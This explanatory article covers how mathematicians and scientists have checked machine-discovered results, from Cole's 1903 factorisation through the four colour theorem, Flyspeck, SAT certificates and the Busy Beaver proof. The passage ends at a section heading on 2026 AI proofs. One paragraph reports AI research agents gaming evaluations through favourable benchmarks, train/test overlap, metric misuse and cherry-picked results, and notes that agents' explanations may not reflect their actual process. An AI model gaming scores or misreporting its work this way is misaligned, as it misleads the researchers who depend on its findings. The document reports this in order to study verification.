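# How scientists have validated machine-discovered solutions they could not have devised

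## Finding a solution and checking it are separate tasks

Machine-discovered solutions are proofs, programs, designs and predictions that a computer found by searching or by learning from data, and that no person had already worked out. The modern record starts in 1976, when mathematicians used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, a statement about colouring maps. Computers have since produced antenna designs, protein structures, chip layouts and drug candidates. Each time, scientists had to decide whether to accept something they could not have found unaided and sometimes could not follow. AI systems now also propose methods for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Researchers disagree about whether these methods are easier to judge than to produce.

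Scientists can accept such results at all because finding an answer and checking it are different jobs, and checking often costs far less.

### The factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1

Anyone who can do long multiplication can multiply two large whole numbers, but finding the factors from the product is much harder. Someone checking a proposed answer has to test only that answer, without going through the wrong candidates that a searcher must reject before finding a right one.

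The number 2⁶⁷ − 1 is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne put it on a list that implied it was prime, or divisible only by 1 and itself. At a meeting in New York on 31 October 1903, the Columbia University mathematician Cole showed in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (1903) that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Cole needed a good deal of theory to find the factors. He knew that any factor must leave a remainder of 1 or 1,207 when divided by 1,608, and he used this and similar tests to search the first sixteen million whole numbers. He found nothing, because the smaller factor is about 194 million. He then tried writing the number as a difference of two squares, x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y) and so gives the factors once x and y are known. One combination of the remaining cases required x to have the form 1,323,536,760t + 1,160,932,384, and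 further elimination left t = 287. That makes x 381,015,982,504 and y 380,822,274,783, and their difference and sum are the two factors.

How long this took is less certain than the usual story suggests. The popular writer Eric Temple Bell reported that Cole had told him it took "three years of Sundays", and also described a silent lecture that ended in applause. Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, found no other source for the three years and warns that historians tend to distrust Bell. Cole's 1904 report for the Society, *The October Meeting of the American Mathematical Society*, mentions about fifty people at the meeting but doesn't mention applause, which he may well have left out because he was reporting on his own talk.

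A doubter can check the arithmetic by multiplying the two factors with a pencil, without settling the history or knowing anything about remainders or squares. The pair of factors is a certificate, meaning data supplied with a result that lets someone check it without repeating the search that found it.

The French mathematician Édouard Lucas had worked on the same family of numbers without certificates. His test shows whether such a number is prime but does not produce its factors. He announced that his calculations indicated that neither 2⁶⁷ − 1 nor 2⁸⁹ − 1 was prime. He was right about the first, but in 1911 a railroad employee named R. E. Powers showed that the second is prime. Readers could not have known from the announcement which result was correct. To test 2¹²⁷ − 1, Lucas moved pawns on a chessboard of 127 by 127 squares, which Corry estimates took 170 to 300 hours. He did this once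 and kept no permanent record of the steps, so he wrote only that he thought he had proved the number prime. It is prime, but anyone who wanted to be sure had to repeat the calculation.

Even a good certificate proves only the claim it belongs to. Multiplying the two factors confirms that they give 2⁶⁷ − 1, but not that they are prime. Checking directly that the larger one is prime would require ruling out divisors up to about 873,000.

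How hard a solution is to find also depends on the methods available at the time. Pomerance's *A Tale of Two Sieves* reports that in 1970 mathematicians could barely factor "hard" numbers of 20 digits, and 2⁶⁷ − 1 has 21. By 1994 they had factored a 129-digit number that a 1970s magazine column had declared safe for 40 quadrillion years. MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole* notes that a computer can now factor Cole's number in a few seconds. The factors Cole presented in 1903 can still be checked by the same multiplication.

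### What a check can and cannot settle

Three questions come up with every machine-discovered result, and a good answer to one of them may leave the others open.

One check is whether the result meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what a solution must do. Cole's specification might be to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 2⁶⁷ − 1. Any check also has a trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the check to be valid, including software, hardware, definitions and people. The trusted base is tiny for a multiplication done by hand, which a second person can redo, but it can be large and partly hidden for a computation done by machine. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give the example of a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated. It starts with random distributions of people, so if the random-number generator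 has a flaw, nobody can trust the output, however good the rest of the program is. They conclude that trust needs a chain of reliable processes, but admit they cannot say where the chain ends.

A result can meet its specification and still not be what people wanted. This doesn't happen with factoring, because people want the factors themselves and can check them directly. Elsewhere, people usually want something they cannot measure directly, such as a safe drug or a sound piece of research, so they measure a proxy instead. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) describes an evaluation of two AI systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up. The evaluators found favourable choices of benchmark, test data that overlapped with training data, misuse of metrics, and results picked after the fact from many attempts. Each of these can produce a good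 score without a good finding. The evaluators needed the logs and code to detect these problems, because a reader of the finished paper could easily miss them.

Engineers who build simulations distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks whether a program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, so a program can pass even if the model is wrong. Validation assesses how well the model represents the real world for its intended use.

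People can check some results without understanding why they work. Multiplication proves that 193,707,721 divides 2⁶⁷ − 1, so nobody needs to know why that number does. Understanding matters more when people want to use a result outside the conditions in which they checked it. It can also show that a specification left something out.

### Opaque discovery, open justification

Philosophers distinguished the origin of an idea from the grounds for believing it long before computers made the distinction pressing. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) observed that how a thinker finds a theorem differs from how they present it to the public, and he called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. Cole's paper contains both. The failed sift of sixteen million numbers belongs to discovery, and a reader can skip it without missing any of the justification, which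 fits on the last line.

Finding a solution and checking it are easy to separate when a person can follow the justification, but computation can make the justification hard to follow. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that matters to whether its output deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Most computer simulations are opaque in this stronger sense because they run too many steps too quickly for any person or group to follow. People therefore have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, a problem Humphreys calls the anthropocentric predicament.

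Beisbart instead treats opacity as a matter of degree, measured by how hard it is for people to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise. This fits neural networks, the systems behind most recent AI, fairly well. Anyone with access to a trained network can read every number in it, but people usually cannot say what those numbers mean in terms of the knots, proteins or earthquakes the network is used to study.

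Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that opacity does not disqualify a network from serious science, provided scientists use the network only in the context of discovery and justify the eventual claim "by means distinct from those used to produce it". Duede bases this argument on two cases.

In the first, mathematicians suspected a link between the geometry of a knot and an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78 per cent of the time on knots it had not seen, where chance would give 25 per cent. A link was therefore likely, and an analysis of the inputs showed that three of them did most of the work. The mathematicians guessed a formula, built awkward knots that broke it, and repaired it into a theorem: there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic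 knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

Here σ is the signature, the slope combines the three inputs that mattered, and vol and inj are two other geometric measures of the knot. The theorem's proof does not use the network, so the theorem would hold even if the network had been right by luck or for bad reasons.

The other case concerns aftershocks. The best existing theory of where they occur scored 0.583 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, and a neural network scored 0.85. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities, found three previously ignored ones that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts, and used them to build a better theory. On Duede's account, geophysicists must then judge that theory by the ordinary standards of their field, without relying on the network.

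Finding and checking are less clearly separate in this case than in the case of the knots. One of the ordinary standards Duede lists is that the new theory predicts better than the old one, so its predictive success is part of the justification. But the theory also ties its predictions to physical quantities that geophysicists can reason about.

### Whether a reliable process is enough

Sometimes the network's output is itself the finding, with no theorem or theory that scientists could justify independently. Duede's example is protein folding, the field of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. Duede argues that high accuracy on test data withheld from training is a reason to pursue an idea, but usually not enough for a discipline to accept a claim. On this view, scientists would need to see how the network reached its output to justify the output itself.

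Durán and Formanek had already defended a more permissive view, which they call computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. A good cup makes another good cup more likely if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine produced it by luck. Durán and Formanek argue that a researcher can likewise be justified in believing the result of a reliable simulation without following its steps.

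Researchers must then show that the method is reliable, and Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for this. These are the verification and validation that engineers already do, robustness analysis (which tests whether differently built models give matching results), the record of past successes and failures with similar techniques, and expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own. Unlike Goldman, they hold that a researcher who relies on a checking procedure must be able to give reasons for trusting that procedure too.

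Two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy, one following individual people and the other moving populations between regions, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak but differed by 5 to 10 per cent on the share of people affected. This agreement, an example of robustness, supports the forecast of timing. But both simulations used exactly the same starting conditions, so an error in those conditions could have made both forecasts wrong in the same way.

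Both sides accept that people can learn from a process they cannot follow, and both look for evidence outside it, but they disagree about what that evidence has to support. Duede wants evidence for the particular claim, while Durán and Formanek let evidence that the process is reliable count as support for its claims. Suppose a network has been right on 95 of 100 hidden cases and now makes a prediction about a case nobody has measured. A reliabilist could believe the prediction, allowing for error, but Duede would treat it as a good reason to measure the case. The dispute makes no practical difference when the claim itself can be easily checked, as Cole's factors can. It matters most when a system makes predictions faster than anyone can test them.

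Reliabilism is difficult to apply to discovery. A record of success supports the next answer only if the next case resembles the earlier ones, and a search for solutions nobody could have devised tends to lead to unfamiliar cases. Durán and Formanek were also writing about simulations, which people program from equations they have chosen. A neural network has no such equations to verify it against, so one of their stronger sources of evidence provides less support there. Duede's standard has a drawback too. Humphreys notes an old question about whether the user of a scientific instrument must know how it works inside, and a strict yes would rule out much accepted science.

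Mo points out that scientists often accept opaque reasoning from one another, partly because a colleague has a reputation to lose, can face sanctions and will answer questions. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, offers none of these safeguards, and its explanations may not reflect how it reached a result. Mo proposes that agents record their work automatically as they go. Current practice falls short of this. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83 per cent had released their code, but only 38 per cent had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

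The same survey ranks the kinds of evidence that can decide whether a machine's result is right. Formal proof checkers come at the top, followed by executable tests and physical measurements, with human judgment and the model's own evaluation near the bottom. Scientists have used most of these kinds of evidence to judge machine-discovered solutions.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main case |
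|---|---|---|
| Proof checking | Each step of an argument follows from earlier ones | The four colour theorem |
| Testing against a specification | A program or circuit does what its specification requires | Programs and circuits found by automated search |
| Physical measurement | A finished object performs as intended | Antennas from evolutionary search |
| Blind test | Predictions match answers hidden from the predictor | AlphaFold's protein structures |
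| Independent comparison | A method beats its rivals when outsiders run the test | Chip layouts from machine learning |
| Later understanding | People can explain why an accepted result works | Machine-found solutions that people later took apart |

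## Computer proofs from the four colour theorem to formal checking

The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough for any flat map, if countries that share a stretch of border must have different colours. Francis Guthrie suspected this in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and it stood for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, announced a proof that used more than 1,000 hours of computer time. According to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*, The New York Times at first refused to report it, because proofs of this theorem "were all false anyway".

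There are infinitely many maps, so no computer could prove the theorem by colouring them one at a time. Appel and Haken needed an argument that reduced the problem to a finite list of cases.

### How a finite list covers every map

If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have the fewest countries, and every map with fewer countries than that could be coloured with four. The proof shows that this smallest map cannot exist. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, explains the two ideas this requires, both of which concern configurations, or small groups of neighbouring countries.

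A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. Mathematicians need to consider only maps in which exactly three countries meet at each corner. A configuration is reducible if any four-colouring of the rest of the map extends to it, either directly or after swapping pairs of colours elsewhere. The smallest map that cannot be four-coloured cannot contain a reducible configuration, because one could remove the configuration, colour the smaller map that remains and then extend the colouring. An unavoidable set made up entirely of reducible configurations therefore proves the theorem.

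Kempe's set had only four members: a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. The first three are reducible, but his argument for the fourth was flawed. Later mathematicians tried to replace that case with larger configurations that they could prove reducible.

Testing whether a configuration is reducible is routine but long. In 1913 George Birkhoff studied a diamond of four five-sided countries, surrounded by a ring of six. The ring has 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen extend to the diamond directly, and the other fifteen do so after colour swaps. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 such colourings, and Appel and Haken needed rings of that size. They estimated that a person working 40-hour weeks would need about five years to check the computer's output for one of the harder configurations by hand.

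Proving that a set is unavoidable takes a different method, which Heinrich Heesch developed and Haken named discharging. Each country with k neighbours starts with a charge of 6 − k, so a pentagon has 1, a hexagon 0 and a heptagon −1. Euler's formula implies that the charges on any map of this kind add up to 12. Moving charge between countries does not change the total, so at least one country always ends up with a positive charge.

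Paul Wernicke's unavoidable set of 1904 shows how this helps. It contains the countries with two, three or four neighbours, a pair of adjacent pentagons, and a pentagon next to a hexagon. Suppose a map contains none of these. Only its pentagons have positive charge, and all their neighbours have seven or more sides. Let each pentagon transfer one fifth of a unit to each of its five neighbours, which leaves it with zero. A heptagon starts at −1, so it needs charge from at least six pentagons to become positive. But if six of its seven neighbours are pentagons, two of them must touch, and the map has no touching pentagons. Larger countries start further below zero and stay negative. No country has a positive charge, yet the total is still 12, which is impossible. So every map contains at least one member of Wernicke's set.

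Wernicke needed one rule for moving charge, but Appel and Haken needed 487. With help from Haken's daughter Dorothea, they applied these rules by hand to about 10,000 neighbourhoods of positively charged countries. Meanwhile the computer tested about 2,000 configurations for reducibility, using programs that Appel wrote with the graduate student John Koch. If a test took longer than 90 minutes on one IBM machine, or 30 minutes on a faster one, they gave up on that configuration and adjusted the rules to replace it with others. The work took about 1,200 hours of computing.

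Appel and Haken's first list had 1,936 configurations. They cut it to 1,482 for publication in 1977, mainly by removing repeats and configurations that contained smaller ones on the list. They later cut it to 1,405. These numbers have no special meaning, since a shorter list was possible, though it could have taken more computer time to check.

An error caught in 1971 had already shown why the computer's part mattered. Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, proved that the four colour theorem would follow if one configuration were reducible in a certain sense. Heesch recognised the configuration and had already listed it as reducible. Shimamoto asked for a recheck anyway, and after 26 hours the computer showed that the configuration was not reducible in that sense.

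### Objections to the computer and errors in the hand-checked part

Haken presented the proof to a packed hall in Toronto in the summer of 1976 and got polite applause. Many mathematicians there suspected, and some perhaps hoped, that the print-outs contained an undetected error. Others complained that the proof did not explain why four colours are enough.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko made the best-known objection, which *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001) summarises. Tymoczko held that a proof must be convincing, formalisable and surveyable, where "surveyable" means that a person can read it through and check it. Nobody could survey the reducibility tests. Mathematicians believed in them because a physical machine had produced a certain output, so Tymoczko concluded that the proof rested on an experiment. In his view, the theorem might well be true, but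 people knew it the way they know results in physics.

Edward Swart, who was close to a proof of his own in 1976, replied that people checking a long proof get tired and make slips, while computers do not. He also suggested a separate name, "agrograms", for results that mathematicians have checked as well as they can but that lack the full authority of theorems. His first point is stronger, because anyone who accepts a long proof done by hand is also relying on experience of how often careful people make mistakes. Tymoczko was right that the computer brought hardware and software into the trusted base, but they were not necessarily its weakest part.

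Most of the known errors were elsewhere. Before the announcement, Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month going through 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes. Most were typing errors, and she corrected all but fifty herself. Correcting the rest took five days. Haken found this reassuring, because if a configuration failed they could easily replace it with others. His argument supports the theorem more than the written proof, since it amounts to saying that small changes would produce a correct version. In the early 1980s a German student, Ulrich Schmidt, checked about 40 per cent of the discharging part for a master's thesis and found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to repair. Wilson reports no other significant error, only a drawing error and some misprints.

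In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the proof and gave up after a week. Thomas writes in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that nobody could verify the computer's part by hand and that, as far as he knew, nobody had independently verified all of the part that was supposed to be checkable by hand. The four spent a year on a new proof along the same lines, with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. A computer checks both halves in a few hours. They wrote the case analysis for unavoidability in a formal language, in about 13,000 lines that a person could in principle read.

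Two of Thomas's students each rewrote one half of the programs, and a student of the mathematician Bojan Mohar wrote programs for both halves. All of them confirmed the results. Thomas concedes that his team did not prove that the compiler (the software that turns a program into machine instructions) or the hardware was correct. But he thinks a person checking the same number of cases would be far more likely to make a mistake than different machines and compilers would be to all make the same error. Separately written programs guard well against bugs, but less well against a mistake in the mathematics they all rely on.

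### Referees give up on the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. That arrangement fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent. In August 1998 Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof that reduced the problem to a finite set of possible counterexamples and used computer programs to eliminate them.

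The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to the proof of the Kepler conjecture. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the review dragged on for years, until they "became exhausted and quit". Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, quote an account by the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias, which says that the referees checked many specific assertions in detail and found them essentially correct every time. They came away strongly convinced that the approach was right, but they could not certify the whole proof.

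The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. The editors also issued a policy that referees might not check the computer parts of a proof line by line, but would look at how the authors had limited possible errors. This was a reasonable response to a practical problem, but it lowered the standard from checking every step to sampling some and judging the methods.

Hales had little patience left, and in January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to write a proof so detailed that a computer could check every step. He says frankly that he wanted to bypass the referees. People would now have to trust a proof assistant, the software used to write and check such a proof, rather than the programs that Hales and Ferguson had written for this one problem in the original proof.

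### How a kernel checks a proof

Proof assistants are large programs, and large programs have bugs. They are still trustworthy because only a small part of each one, the kernel, decides whether a step is valid.

A toy kernel for arithmetic shows the idea. Write S(x) for the number after x, so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Two axioms define addition:

- A: x + 0 = x
- B: x + S(y) = S(x + y)

The kernel has three rules. It can replace the letters in an axiom with particular numbers, put S in front of both sides of an equation, and chain two equations when the right side of the first is identical to the left side of the second. A proof that 1 + 1 = 2 then takes four steps:

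1. Put S(0) for x and 0 for y in B: S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0).
2. Put S(0) for x in A: S(0) + 0 = S(0).
3. Put S in front of both sides of line 2: S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)).
4. Chain lines 1 and 3: S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)).

At step 4 the kernel compares the right side of line 1 with the left side of line 3, symbol by symbol, and rejects the step if they differ. This check doesn't depend on what addition is for or how anyone thought of the proof. A person could have typed the four lines, or a search program could have found them after a million failures. If a bug makes the search program propose a bad step, the kernel will reject it.

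HOL Light, the main proof assistant in Flyspeck, has a kernel with ten rules of inference and three axioms. A theorem is a type of data that only the kernel can create. Other parts of the system may carry out thousands of steps at a user's command, but each step has to go through the kernel, which is a few hundred lines long. Experts have examined those lines closely and have used formal proof to verify the kernel itself. Coq, now called Rocq, instead builds a complete proof as an object that its kernel then checks.

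Formal checking still relies on a small trusted base. This includes the kernel, which can have bugs, as Lean's did in 2026, and the programming language and machine it runs on. It also includes the axioms, the definitions and the statement of the theorem. A kernel can confirm that a statement follows from the definitions, but not that the statement means what readers think it means. For example, if someone defined "map" to include only maps with three countries, the kernel would accept a very short proof of the four colour theorem.

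### Formal proofs of the two theorems

Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, finished a formal proof of the four colour theorem in Coq in September 2004. He first defined "map" and "four-colourable" precisely, and Coq's kernel then checked about 60,000 lines. In *The Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier says that people need to review only the statement of the theorem and that the other 99.8 per cent is self-checking.

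This answers part of Tymoczko's objection. The proof, once formalisable only in principle, has now been formalised, and people can survey the part that still needs human judgment. They still have to trust that a machine ran the kernel correctly, but the same kernel checks many other proofs, so it gets much more scrutiny than a program written for one theorem.

Gonthier formalised the approach of Robertson and colleagues, so his result does not certify Appel and Haken's 487 rules or their microfiche pages. It does confirm their theorem and the existence of an unavoidable set of reducible configurations, the idea they had based their proof on. The work also changed the mathematics, because a kernel cannot use a drawing to establish which countries lie next to each other. Gonthier instead represented maps by hypermaps, structures that record in symbols how the pieces fit together. Casselman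 (2008), in *About the Cover*, notes that making a proof rigorous enough for a computer often forces people to understand the original much more clearly.

Flyspeck took longer. A large international team finished it in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years and about half a million lines of proof. Its formal statement avoids the idea of density in infinite space. It treats a packing as a set of points, the centres of balls of radius 1, with any two at least 2 apart. For every such packing there must be a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most

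πr³/√18 + c·r²

of the points. Dividing by r³ gives the density, π/√18, plus an error of at most c/r, which shrinks to nothing as the sphere grows. A reader who wants to know what the computer checked has to work through this statement, but it takes up a few lines, where the written part of the proof runs to 300 pages.

Three large computations remained. One classifies the graphs (networks of points and links) that could describe a counterexample, another solves many linear optimisation problems, and the third proves nearly a thousand inequalities. Arithmetic is very slow when every operation has to pass through a kernel, and proving the inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

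Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious was in what they call the main estimate, the hardest part of the original text, and they repaired it. They say they did not verify the 1998 proof. Hales had rebuilt the argument around a better way to divide up space, which Christian Marchal found in 2007. As with the four colour theorem, the theorem was formally checked, but nobody had checked the earlier proof in full.

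*A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) gave the project's ultimate aim as a complete proof inside a single proof assistant. But the team classified the graphs in one system, Isabelle, and translated the resulting statement by hand into another, HOL Light, which accepts it as an assumption. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project. If someone had copied a condition wrongly, the combined proof would have a gap even if both systems had worked perfectly.

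### Certificates for a negative answer

Cole could prove his result by showing two factors, but some problems require proof that nothing of a certain kind exists, which no example can provide. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete Pythagorean triple, which is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. One part of the answer can be shown by example, and the other requires proof that no example exists.

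In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two sets so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple (three numbers with a² + b² = c²), but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. Given a suitable division, a computer can check the first claim in a second. Proving the second claim means ruling out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ divisions.

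They turned the question into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, which is to determine whether any choice of true and false values meets a list of conditions. Each number gets a variable that is true if the number belongs to the first group. The conditions are that each triple has at least one true variable and at least one false one. A SAT solver searches for values that meet all the conditions. If it finds none, it can produce a certificate, written during the search, that a separate program can check without relying on the solver.

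A very small case shows what such a certificate contains. Take two variables, x and y, and four conditions:

- x or y is true
- x is true or y is false
- x is false or y is true
- x or y is false

The first line of the certificate is "x is true". The checker tests this by setting x to false. The first condition then makes y true and the second makes y false, so x cannot be false. The second and last line is "contradiction". With x true, the third condition makes y true and the fourth makes it false, so no choice of values works. The checker established this by following forced consequences, without searching. Real certificates have billions of such lines. They can also include lines that do not follow from the earlier ones, as long as a mechanical test shows that adding them cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable.

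For 7,825, the team split the problem into a million parts and ran them on 800 processor cores for about two days. The certificate came to almost 200 terabytes, too much to share, so they published 68 gigabytes of data that anyone can use to regenerate it in about 13,000 hours of processor time. Checking it takes another 16,000 hours, compared with 35,000 for the original solution.

Checking therefore took almost half as much computation as solving. The certificate mainly helps by letting a doubter trust a checker that applies a few fixed rules, rather than a complicated solver with settings tuned by hand for this problem. The doubter must also confirm that the conditions express the question correctly, but the program that wrote them has just 19 lines.

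The computation yielded one short, partial explanation. Every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one group and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 cannot join either group. But only the computer can show that every valid division has this property.

### What a certificate exposed in Lam's problem

If a search finds nothing and leaves no certificate, people who doubt the result can only repeat the search. Mathematicians did this in looking for a projective plane of order ten. A projective plane is a system of points and lines in which any two lines meet in exactly one point and any two points lie on exactly one line. One of order ten would have 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line. In 1989 Clement Lam, Larry Thiel and Stanley Swiercz finished a search that had taken about 27 months on one computer and three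 months on a Cray supercomputer, and found no such plane. A second search, by D. J. Roy in 2011, also found none.

In *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020) used SAT solvers and certificates to recheck whether a projective plane of order ten exists, and they too found none. They had already settled one of the easier cases in *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020), with about a terabyte of proofs. The proofs for the hardest case took up about 110 tebibytes, and checking them took some 33,000 hours, about twice as long as the search.

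They did find mistakes in the earlier work. All the searches proceed in stages, first listing the ways to fill in one corner of a table and then trying to extend each of them. Everyone agreed that the first corner has 66 essentially different forms, of which 45 need a computer search. For the next stage the 1989 search counted 639,624 ways to continue, and the certificates establish 639,075. The totals differ by less than a tenth of one per cent, but this hides larger errors. The counts disagree in eight of the 45 cases, and the errors partly cancel out:

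| Case | 1989 search | Count with certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7,397 | 7,059 |
| 12 | 10,966 | 10,635 |
| 16 | 5,958 | 8,040 |
| 23 | 8,033 | 7,971 |
| 39 | 1,010 | 505 |
| 56 | 1,554 | 794 |
| 58 | 4,329 | 4,188 |
| 66 | 662 | 168 |

Counting too many is probably harmless, because it suggests that the program examined some possibilities twice. The error in case 16 is more serious. The 1989 figure is 2,082 too low, so the search seems to have missed possibilities that could have included a plane. Roy's total agrees with neither of the others. Bright and colleagues could not find out what went wrong, because the old code and data no longer exist.

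Two independent searches had reached the same correct answer even though their intermediate steps conflicted. This makes a second program's confirmation weaker grounds for accepting a result, at least when the expected answer is "nothing found", because a program that skips part of the search will also report nothing.

The new result is not a complete formal proof either, because it relies on theorems from the 1970s and 1980s that nobody has formalised and on scripts that nobody has proved correct. Bright and colleagues think existing tools could close these gaps, and others have closed similar gaps for the Pythagorean triples.

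### A proof from a pseudonymous contributor

The work on the fifth Busy Beaver value was a harder social test of formal checking, because hardly anyone could vouch for the people involved. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. Some machines eventually stop when started on a blank tape, and others run for ever. The Busy Beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that a machine with n internal states and two symbols can take before it stops. No single method can compute S(n) for every n.

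In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that none runs longer before stopping, someone had to show that every remaining machine runs for ever. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, describe earlier attempts that outsiders could hardly check. A 2003 program left 43 machines undecided, and its code, about 6,000 lines, was undocumented. A 2008 attempt relied on 900 proofs by hand that its author apparently never released. Even the published 1983 proof of S(4), the equivalent maximum for four-state machines, relied for the last few machines on print-outs inspected "to the author's satisfaction".

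In 2022 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin started an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge. Its contributors wrote programs called deciders, each of which can prove that the machines in some family never stop. At first the project accepted a decider only if a second person had independently reproduced it with matching results and its author had supplied an ordinary written proof that the method was sound.

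In the spring of 2024, a contributor known only as mxdys made these rules unnecessary by releasing a Coq proof that S(5) = 47,176,870. The proof draws on two years of the group's work and adds new methods. It removes duplicates and irrelevant variations from the roughly 16.7 trillion possible five-state machines, then deals with the remaining 181,385,789 one by one. The deciders handle all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the proof for another takes almost 7,000 lines.

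Some contributors are anonymous, and most have no academic post. Mo counts reputation among scientists' reasons to trust a colleague, but a contributor using a pseudonym puts little of it at stake. The proof made up for this by leaving readers very little to take on trust. A reader who trusts Coq only has to check a 121-line file containing the statement and its definitions, and can read it without expertise in Coq. Mathematicians widely accept the one additional axiom the proof uses, that two functions are equal if they give equal results for every input.

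Coq experts later joined the project to review the proof. They also ruled out the possibility that it exploited a bug in Coq to obtain a false result, a risk that matters more when nobody knows the author. The first version took 13 hours to check on an ordinary laptop. A faster version takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores, but it uses a feature that compiles the calculations into machine code, so the compiler must be trusted too.

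### Proof as a social process

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe theorems through a social process, not by checking formal derivations. As Calude retells it, a proof starts as a message or some notes on a napkin. Colleagues pass it around, restate it, use it and connect it to other results, and the theorem becomes credible if it survives. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were writing against program verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that software is correct. They predicted that such proofs would be too long and dull for anyone to read or reuse, so the social process could never start. Lipton (2009), in *The Four Color Theorem*, still held that the best way to be sure of a proof is to see other people use it, generalise it and prove the result again.

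The history of the four colour theorem partly supports this. Mathematicians grew more confident in the theorem because Robertson and colleagues proved it again and Thomas's student Tom Fowler extended their method to a further conjecture. But the same process let Kempe's false proof stand for eleven years, and twelve referees could not finish checking Hales's proof, which was correct. Long formal proofs are also less inert than the three predicted, since the Busy Beaver proof reuses formal proofs that other contributors had written for 12 of its 13 hardest machines.

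Formal checking has also changed what people have to judge. They still had to decide whether 121 lines state the right theorem, whether Coq deserves trust and whether someone might have tricked it. They discussed these questions in public, and experts endorsed the answers by name. These tasks are small enough for people to finish, unlike refereeing the Kepler proof.

Mathematicians have disagreed about whether such a result counts as a proof. Lipton attended a Royal Society meeting on the subject in 2004, where most of the eminent mathematicians present argued against computer proofs. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed Appel, Haken, Swart and others for his history of mechanised proof, and many of the remarks in Wilson's account come from those interviews. Wilson also describes a mathematics department head who refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students, reasoning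 that no first-rate mathematician would now look for a decent proof because the credit for being first had gone.

MacKenzie's book *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) describes the same disagreement in industry, where money depended on it. In the 1980s, British defence researchers developed a microprocessor called VIPER, which its promoters said had been mathematically proved correct. A company that had licensed the technology sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging that this claim was false. The company went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no judge had to rule on what counts as a proof.

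## The AI proofs of 2026 and the checks they passed

During 2026 AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and people accepted the answers for very different reasons. In May a group of experts read one argument and rewrote it. In July anyone willing to do the algebra could confirm a counterexample. In November an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as millions of lines of code with no readable paper, and experts vouched for it within a day because proof checkers had accepted it.

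### Nine mathematicians rewrite the unit distance argument

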